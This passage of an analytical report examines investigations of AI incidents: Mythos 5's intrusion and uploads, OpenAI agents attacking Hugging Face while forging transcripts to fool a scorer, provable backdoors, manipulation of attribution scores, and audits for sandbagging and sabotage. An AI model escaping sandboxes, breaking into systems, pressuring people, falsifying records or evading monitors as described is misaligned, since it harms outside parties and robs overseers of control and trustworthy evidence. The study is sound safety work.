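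The other tool was the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. Anthropic gives no comparison rate for this signal, and the tool often produces false statements, so it is hard to know whether 19% is high.

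In a further analysis, 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (about 4%) produced stable descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may have a harmless explanation. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the descriptions may only reflect that text. Anthropic considers the white-box results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive.

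For the internal research model, the same tools mostly found no sign of hidden doubts in the original reasoning. This would be even weaker evidence for a maker to cite in the model's defence, because the tools can miss beliefs the model has as well as report ones it doesn't.

Anthropic's researchers trust the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They are less sure about resampling and interpretability, which are sensitive to implementation details. Yet the July mistake came from relying on the chain of thought. Anthropic acknowledges that reading it works only if the model knows why it acted and reports this honestly, which was in doubt here.

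All the percentages also call for caution because language models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand. The company is most confident in comparisons between conditions that the same grader scored. By that standard, the resampling at action 67 is the best evidence against the July explanation, and the contrast between 79% and 1% is less reliable than it looks.

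### The other two models

For Opus 4.7, belief in a simulation had little to do with the attack. In follow-up questions it said that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it was authorised to enter the company's systems 75% of the time. Anthropic replayed the attack with different additions to the transcript:

| Addition to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's system |
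|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the system denying permission | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| A direct note that access was prohibited | 0% |

The model therefore responded to evidence about permission but seldom looked for any. The question of whether it was authorised appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model answered every time that it had none.

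The internal research model was one of the main reasons for optimism in July, because it stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model continue for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. The model always backed off if Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did if the statement was that the internet was simulated.

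The original run was therefore evidence of what the model could do, but poor evidence of what it usually did. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

One result for this model does support the emphasis on the harness. When Anthropic edited the instructions to offer a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every run within four turns of losing its target. The lack of a working way to quit also mattered in a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness made the command fail.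 It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside system.

### Harness and model together

Mythos 5 could not have reached PyPI without the open connection, whatever its tendencies, so the connection was a but-for cause. Testing whether the tendency was also a but-for cause requires a comparison model that lacks it. Anthropic came closest when it let other models take the next turn at action 67. Mythos 5 itself went ahead in about 77% of runs. If we treat each substitute as Mythos 5 without the defect, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a lower bound on the probability that the defect was necessary for going ahead.

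| Substitute | Went ahead | Lower bound on the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 15% | about 81% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 20% | about 74% |
| Most of the others | about 33–47% | about 39–57% |

The bound depends heavily on the choice of substitute, and none of these models is Mythos 5 with only its recklessness removed. Some may share the defect, which would make the bounds too low. Järviniemi and colleagues, who studied Mythos 5's separate attack in the UK institute's tests, found similar but less prominent problems in other developers' models. The test also covers only one turn, after 66 actions by Mythos 5, and a model that declines once may go ahead later. Even so, every substitute in the table went ahead much less often from the same text with the same apparent connection, so Mythos 5's tendency very probably made a difference.

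The intrusion thus needed both the connection and the tendency, so each is a cause under the but-for test and all of Halpern and Pearl's definitions, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. None of these measures supports the judgement that the incident was closer to a failure of one than of the other. A company might still rank the two by how easily it could have prevented each, or by which is more likely to cause harm again, but those questions are separate from what caused this intrusion.

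Anthropic notes that the testers in the UK incident had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model attacked an outsider there too. Both attacks required an open connection, but the UK attack happened without a misconfiguration.

The July explanation was right that Mythos 5's uncertainty about its surroundings mattered, since one plain sentence about the public internet stopped the uploads by the original route. Anthropic's mistake was to treat the belief as imposed by the environment, when the model's own handling of the evidence had helped sustain it.

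### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then looked for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Its researchers built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke such reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had another model grade the severity from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6.

They also searched records from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks called environments. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. In some computer-use tasks, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. The rate of this behaviour fell from 0.65% to 0.14% in those groups of tasks. Anthropic infers that its environments did not directly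 reward the behaviour.

That is a negative causal claim about training, and a fall in the average rate is only weak evidence for it. Suppose a tenth of the tasks reward an excuse, and its rate doubles from 4% to 8% in those tasks but halves from 4% to 2% in the rest. The overall rate falls from 4% to 2.6%, even though training on some tasks is teaching the excuse. The excuses about simulation were in fact concentrated in a small subset of tasks, some of which had no available solution.

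The tendency could also have come from rewards for something else. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat to earn rewards. In a simulation based on the attack by OpenAI's models, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of the eight other models tested ever did. Searching the records for biased reasoning would not reveal such a cause. Anthropic suspects that this kind of cheating is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox, the sealed environment in which they work. It also thinks that flaws in its training environments may have contributed to the July incidents. Its finding is therefore best read as meaning only that it found no direct incentive.

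A comparison of training branches offers a more positive lead. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment environments, which are tasks designed to teach a model to respect limits, and another version without them. In one type of environment, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The version trained without these environments did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

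After the incidents, Anthropic's researchers returned to a checkpoint from the middle of training, which scored about 5.2 on average for biased reasoning. The released Mythos 5, trained further from that checkpoint, scored about 4.1. A new branch with more alignment environments scored about 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the early environments out was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

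The experiment is good evidence that a broad set of alignment environments reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Anthropic's original decision to leave some out. The new branch received a wider range of environments than Anthropic had left out. The second of the two original versions also had a reward that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which might itself discourage a model from stopping to ask whether a target is in scope. Anthropic doesn't report replaying action 67 with the new branch, which would have provided a closer substitute than any in the table. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the missing environments were a but-for cause of the upload.

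### The negative claims that remain

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew one negative claim and kept several others. It writes that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in the four incidents. This claim rests mainly on reading the transcripts. Because they record the model's commands, they are fairly strong evidence about visible acts such as deleting a log, but a separate record would strengthen the claim. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a letter asking for a second time whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had not addressed the question in its first reply.

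The transcripts are weaker evidence that the model did not withhold its doubts. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm twice as often in a supposedly private note, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. The model's reasoning could also mislead a reader even if the model did not intend it to. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as permitted. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

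The claim also doesn't extend to Mythos 5 in general. According to the UK institute's own account of its incident (AISI, 2026), the model created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the model rewrote the recorded history of its code changes when someone challenged it. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty in that case.

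Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task. Again the evidence is the transcripts, in which even the strangest steps served the exercise. For example, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. But a transcript doesn't show which of two goals a model had if both would lead to the same actions. The internal model's readiness to use the exit command is better evidence, because a model with another reason to stay online would have been less likely to leave. Anthropic reports no such test for Mythos 5. Mythos 5's willingness to stop after a new reminder of scope also suggests that it had no other goal, though less clearly.

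Anthropic also considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for doubt. In simulated software and data work unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its sandbox in 59% of runs. The tendency was therefore not confined to hacking exercises, though the figure doesn't predict how often users would see such attempts, because the researchers had made the tasks impossible to complete any other way.

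Anthropic reports finding no other incident of similar or worse severity. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth incident, so Anthropic searched a broader set of about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged. This search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

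### METR's investigation

An outside investigator could test these claims with less stake in the result. In September Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had agreed to investigate all four incidents. METR received wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

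The eight weeks after the announcement ended in early November. In late November, METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents. This is only weak evidence that no report existed, because the list also omitted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had come out on 5 November. The investigation has no known findings that could confirm or contradict Anthropic's account.

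METR's other publications on Anthropic that autumn don't fill the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's own August report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, but to assess risks more generally.

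The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and interview staff. They should also establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, which Anthropic's own search left unresolved. It is unclear how much of its findings METR can publish. In its November assessment of AI-assisted research, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

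## Hidden defects, altered records and models no longer available

Anthropic's remaining negative claims rest mainly on transcripts produced by its models and held by the company. Such evidence is weaker if someone had a reason to hide the defect. A person who plants a backdoor wants it to go undetected, a maker facing a lawsuit would like its tests to find no effect, and a model may alter its own records to get a better score.

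### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who controls training can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The meaning of "undetectable" depends on what the bank can examine.

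- With query access, the bank can submit inputs and see the outputs. No efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This result covers any training procedure for classifiers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- With full access, the bank also has the weights and the training data. No efficient algorithm can tell whether the model came from the honest training procedure or the backdoored one. This result covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer of randomly generated features. It assumes that some well-studied problems are hard: lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers, or, for a second type of network, a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

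The full-access proof doesn't extend to today's large models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to some language models in 2024. But according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the 2024 method is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

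Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden in deep networks that have a fixed random first layer and meet certain limits on the later layers. The backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same. Even someone with unlimited computing power could do little better than guessing when trying to distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one.

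These proofs limit any general claim that a model is clean. Suppose an investigator starts from a 30% probability that a model contains such a backdoor. A test that can't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones gives a null result equally often for both, so a null result leaves the probability at 30%. If the two kinds differ by an error of 1%, even the best combination of tests lowers it only to 29.8%. The maker can still test a named defect that it knows how to remove, such as the pounds rule, but it can't use these tests to rule out every defect.

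An incident can supply evidence that an earlier inspection lacked. In the full-access construction, anyone who sees one input both before and after it is altered to activate the backdoor can activate the backdoor on other inputs. An investigator who recovered both versions of a loan application could therefore expose the backdoor. In the query-access construction, seeing both versions doesn't let an observer activate the backdoor on other inputs.

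The theorems don't establish how hard it is to find accidental defects, because those aren't built around a secret key. Bogdanov and colleagues do show that honest models of the type they studied also contain weaknesses no efficient algorithm can find. But inputs that trigger such a weakness must be extremely rare in ordinary use, or random testing would find them. Such weaknesses are therefore unlikely to explain a wrong answer to a nurse's routine question, unless someone deliberately activated one.

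### Who could plant such a backdoor

An outsider who can only poison training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples (the responses the attacker pairs with them). The model acquires such a backdoor by learning the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule.

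Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. When the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing. No setting produced a backdoor that worked well and that defenders couldn't reconstruct.

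The defender still needs the examples. The poisoned data in these tests contained up to 10,000 triggers, but an incident may supply only one. In another experiment, the defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, which worked for moderately complicated triggers but failed in most runs when a trigger combined ten separate strings. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing a backdoor rather than determining whether one exists.

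According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor enters by another route, such as the weights or the randomness used in training. The people best placed to plant one therefore work for the maker or for a supplier that trains its models. To rule out tampering, a maker has to account for its own staff as well as outside attackers.

This also affects the signed training record a maker could use to show what its model learned from. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer could run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. So recording the seed is not enough if the maker chose it. They suggest that the customer could supply the randomness, or that several servers could generate it together, as long as at least one is honest.

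### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. Its proofs cover tasks in which the right answers closely follow certain simple rules, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees.

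Suppose a simplified dosing tool should always give 15 mg per kilogram, but someone has corrupted its answer for a child of exactly 10 kg. The hospital can split the weight at random, for instance into 7.3 kg and 2.7 kg, and ask for both doses. The tool gives 109.5 mg and 40.5 mg, which add up to the correct 150 mg. The hospital repeats this with other random splits and takes the most common total. It gets the correct dose without having to find the corrupted answer.

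The method could also help a maker deny causation. If the cleaned tool still gives the disputed dose, the original answer probably didn't depend on a rare planted exception, and the maker can argue this without identifying a particular backdoor. But the test wouldn't rule out the faulty pounds rule as the cause. The tool would apply that rule to every part of the 22 lb, and the doses would still add up to 330 mg. The method also wouldn't work for most of what a chatbot writes, because no simple function gives the right answer.

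### Manipulated explanations and scores

An explanation can mislead even a person who reads it correctly. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race but appeared harmless when examined with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each input feature contributed to a decision.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, showed that data suppliers can manipulate attribution scores. They considered a scheme that pays suppliers according to how often their examples rank among the 100 most influential for a test output. A dishonest supplier that slightly altered its own examples raised its payments to between 2.1 and 4.6 times the original amount if it knew the general distribution of the training data, and to between 1.9 and 6.4 times if it could only query the model. The abstract describes these results as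 inflation of at least 200% and of 185% to 643%, respectively, but these percentages express the new payment as a share of the old one, so 100% would mean no change.

A maker accused over the forum pages would want those pages' scores to look low. It could do this by raising the scores of other documents enough to push the pages out of the top 100. In the strongest of these attacks, the altered examples' share of the top places rose from about 1% to 6%, so they displaced only a small part of the list.

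The party that trains the model can also manipulate influence scores, which estimate the effect of deleting a training example. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained substitute models to make randomly chosen examples rank as the most influential of all. Depending on the dataset, they succeeded for 64–88% of the examples while losing no more than three points of accuracy. They calculated the scores honestly, so an auditor who repeated the calculation on the substitute model would get the same result.

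The models were small and linear, and the researchers also proved that some examples resist this manipulation. To use the attack after an incident, a maker would have to present the substitute as the model that gave the disputed answer. A digital fingerprint of the deployed weights, deposited with an outside party before the incident, would expose the switch.

Other researchers have since found similar weaknesses. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) manipulated a related measure in image classifiers using only access to the model's outputs. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) shows that when several parties train a model together, someone can distort attribution without harming the model's overall performance.

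Defences have also improved. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate how far attribution scores could move if the training data changed by a limited amount. For one image classifier, they guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs of training examples, compared with 0% when they measured changes in the ordinary way. The guarantee wouldn't stop a developer from substituting a different model.

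*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a protocol for cases where only the developer has the computing power to calculate the attribution scores. An outsider retrains the model on random parts of the data and exchanges two messages with the developer. The outsider either receives nearly optimal scores or, with high probability, discovers that the developer cheated. The number of retrainings doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, but both sides must first agree on the training data and procedure.

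The outsider still needs many retrainings to estimate the effect of a single document accurately. The number of retrainings grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is how far the scores' mean squared error may exceed the best possible. Suppose the scores predict the lead of "330" over "150" in logits, and each random subset includes about half the data. If ε is 0.01, the predicted effect of deleting one forum page can still be wrong by up to 0.2 logits, even though 1/ε² is already 10,000. Even the best possible scores of this kind can miss the joint effect of many near-duplicates.

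Karchmer and colleagues note that the protocol also applies to the contributions of a model's internal components. It looks more practical for these ablations, because the outsider runs the model with random components switched off instead of retraining it. Doing 10,000 runs on a short prompt is feasible, but the maker must let the outsider run them.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message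 board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents had falsified some of the evidence. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. The investigators found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

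All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for more extensive falsification and found none, though a sufficiently good forgery might leave no trace. They argue that if agents had managed such forgeries, some cases of intermediate severity would probably have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but their automated search missed some known falsifications, including those by the agent that founded the message board.

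Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and the investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that would have made it easier to alter messages. The investigators think important changes to the messages are unlikely but can't rule them out.

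They also couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so they could read its reasoning but couldn't change the evidence at a key moment and see whether it still attacked. Re-runs of this kind overturned Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers, to get through transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. The model overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no specific case of the model lying, but they can't rule it out.

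OpenAI gave reasons for several of the limits on the investigation.

| Limit | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|
| The main model was unavailable | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred research access, including for its own researchers |
| The period began on 26 June | A model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that day |
| The period ended on 13 July | The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then |
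| The report could quote only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning | Intellectual property |
| Individual actions had no recorded times | Reconstructing them would have taken too much time and computing power |

The end date has some independent support, because Hugging Face also reports cutting off the agents on 13 July. But the chosen period excluded both the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

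The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, partly because an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended. How the behaviour had arisen in training was outside the scope, so the investigation could support an explanation based on the test environment but couldn't trace a defect to its source. Like the open internet connection in Anthropic's case, the impossible tasks may have been necessary for the attack without being the only cause.

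OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that every removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Even so, they stand by their substantive conclusions on the seven questions, though they call the answers preliminary. OpenAI had invited them back twice and replaced a selection of about 285 transcripts with a much fuller set, which led them to expand and revise their findings considerably. Their positive findings are the most secure, because thousands of messages and transcripts record the collaboration and the attack. Their finding that agents didn't falsify records extensively is weaker, because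 it depends on the same records and on a search known to miss cases.

### Records made before the incident

*HANSARD*, the design for preserving evidence about AI agents, starts from the problem that the suspects produce the record. A common remedy is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an entry later creates a mismatch. Such a log can prove that nobody has changed the recorded entries, but not that every event was recorded.

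*HANSARD* places recorders outside the agents' control at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This method works only on monitored channels. At OpenAI, some of the falsification took place in background processes, and a recorder that captured only the command an agent appeared to issue might have accurately recorded the wrong command. A separate record of network traffic would have given the investigators something to compare it with.

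If the company controls the recorders, it could omit events before they are numbered. *HANSARD* addresses this by having different organisations, such as the model's maker and the supplier of a tool, keep separate logs and continuously publish their fingerprints. A false entry in one log should then conflict with another. The fingerprints reveal no confidential content and cost little to keep for years, so they can outlast the records, but they can't restore lost content.

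Before the system starts work, the operator also publishes a signed statement of what it will record and for how long. An investigator can then distinguish evidence the operator never promised to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

The design also requires stronger evidence for stronger claims. A complete log from one source supports only a description of what it recorded. A causal claim needs replays with the suspected cause removed, and blaming a named party also needs independent records from different organisations. If investigators find no cause in the replays, they should report that they found none within a stated search limit, and "never exoneration".

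*HANSARD* records the seed, the settings, the tools' responses and a fingerprint of the model version so that runs can be replayed. The fingerprint only identifies the model, so a replay also requires someone to have kept the weights and the serving software. OpenAI encrypted its research model, so it may still be possible to test it. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but approved investigators could run it in a secure facility without the weights being released.

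*HANSARD* is still only a design. Its creators don't know whether recording at all five points would be practical in normal operation, and no one can add missing records after an incident.

### When only the maker can run the tests

If the maker alone can run the tests and decide which results to publish, it has a conflict of interest even when its records are good. In the earlier example, a null result from a test with a 20% miss rate lowered the probability that the pounds rule was the cause from 30% to about 8%. The 8% figure holds only if the maker chose the test in advance.

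Suppose the maker runs five such tests, independent of one another, and publishes only one that came out null. If the rule was the cause, the chance of at least one null result is still 67%. A reader who knows about this selection should therefore lower the probability that the rule was the cause only to about 22%. If the maker had published all five and all were null, that probability would be about 0.01%. This last figure is too low for real tests, which often share a weakness such as self-repair, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the unpublished results.

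The maker can reduce this problem by depositing a plan of its tests with an outside party, along with the exact model and the size of effect it will treat as negligible. A numbered log of every run would then reveal any tests the maker left out. This works even better if an outsider chooses some of the tests and the analysts run the positive controls without knowing which copies of the model contain a planted defect.

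An outsider also needs control over the scope of the investigation. If the maker supplies only the transcripts it considers relevant, or excludes the training period, an honest analysis of the remaining evidence can still mislead. METR's investigators pointed out gaps in the first set of transcripts they received, and OpenAI agreed to supply a much fuller set, but it could have refused.

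## How often investigations miss a defect that is there

Even an independent investigator with complete records can overlook a defect. Finding no defect is therefore strong evidence that none exists only if the method's miss rate is low.

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents like the nurse's, and the pounds rule caused 300 of them. An investigator's method detects the rule's role in 70% of those cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 700. It gives a clean finding in 90 cases where the rule was the cause and in 630 where it wasn't. Since 90 of the 720 clean findings are wrong, a clean finding lowers the probability that the rule was the cause from 30% to 12.5%.

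Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after a clean finding = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

The odds start at 3 to 7. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio for a clean finding, 0.3/0.9, gives 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%. To lower that to 1%, the method could miss only about 6 of the 300 cases, a detection rate of about 98%. False alarms also weaken a clean finding. If the method still missed 30% of the 300 cases but flagged half of the 700 others, a clean finding would leave a probability of about 20%.

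Measuring how often auditors miss defects requires knowing which defects are there, so researchers plant defects in models and ask auditors to find them. Most of these experiments test whether auditors find the defect, not whether they can tell that it caused a particular output. The results apply most directly to a maker who claims that no defect was responsible. A maker who denies only that the pounds rule was responsible already knows what to look for and may be less likely to miss it.

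### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden problem and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game in 2025. They trained a model to try to please the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four results are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

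AI agents can repeat the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning, so an outsider without access to the weights or the data would probably do worse. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high.

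In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. The auditors received five models, of which two underperformed and three were sound. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations, they classified only one model correctly. They judged one of the underperforming models fit to deploy and accused all three sound ones with more than 90% confidence.

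The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. They caught the model they had missed and cleared one sound model, but they no longer flagged the underperforming model they had caught before. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

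A more successful game involved models that did not try to hide their behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it summarised about 2,100 of them. A maker that offers a clean summary as evidence should therefore let investigators read the most suspicious transcripts behind it.

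### AI agents as auditors

In AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit, and one correct guess counted as success.

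The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped with some models and made results worse with others. Average success across all the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

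The miss rate also depended heavily on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits (a 6% miss rate) but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 (a 73% miss rate). A maker therefore can't apply a miss rate measured on one kind of defect to another.

Newer models are better auditors, but they still miss a lot. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested people and AI models on 22 research transcripts containing 33 acts of sabotage. People with AI assistance fully identified 17.4% of these acts, compared with 25.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 31.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

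Judging whether a transcript contained any sabotage was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra rated a random sabotaged transcript as more suspicious than a random clean one about 74% of the time, compared with 59% for people and 50% for guessing. If its suspicion scores for clean and sabotaged transcripts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of clean transcripts would catch about 36% of sabotaged ones.

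The table shows how much a clean finding would lower a starting probability of 30% at several of these detection rates. It assumes a 10% false alarm rate throughout, but the experiments did not measure that rate.

| Source of the detection rate | Defects found | Probability after a clean finding |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI agent, hidden-aim game | 13% | 29% |
| AuditBench, hardest group of models | 22% | 27% |
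| AuditBench, chat alone | 35.5% | 23% |
| Pooled AI agents, hidden-aim game | 42% | 22% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 17% |
| Rate needed to reach 1% | 98% | 1% |

To prove a detection rate of 98%, a maker would have to find the defect in about 150 planted cases without a miss, by the same reasoning as for zero wrong doses in n runs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) followed good practice on a smaller scale. It used AI models from three developers to check research agents' work for cheating, and tested these auditors on five runs known to contain cheating. The auditors reliably detected the obvious cheating in these runs, but even a perfect score on five cases is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%.

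### Planted and natural defects

Natural defects may be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this training leaves traces in the model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these traces was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

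Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by several methods. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, so that could not explain differences in detection. An AI investigator used an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it from training data written to teach it, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. When the researchers worked the quirk into a model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a natural defect might arise, the rate was 10.8%.

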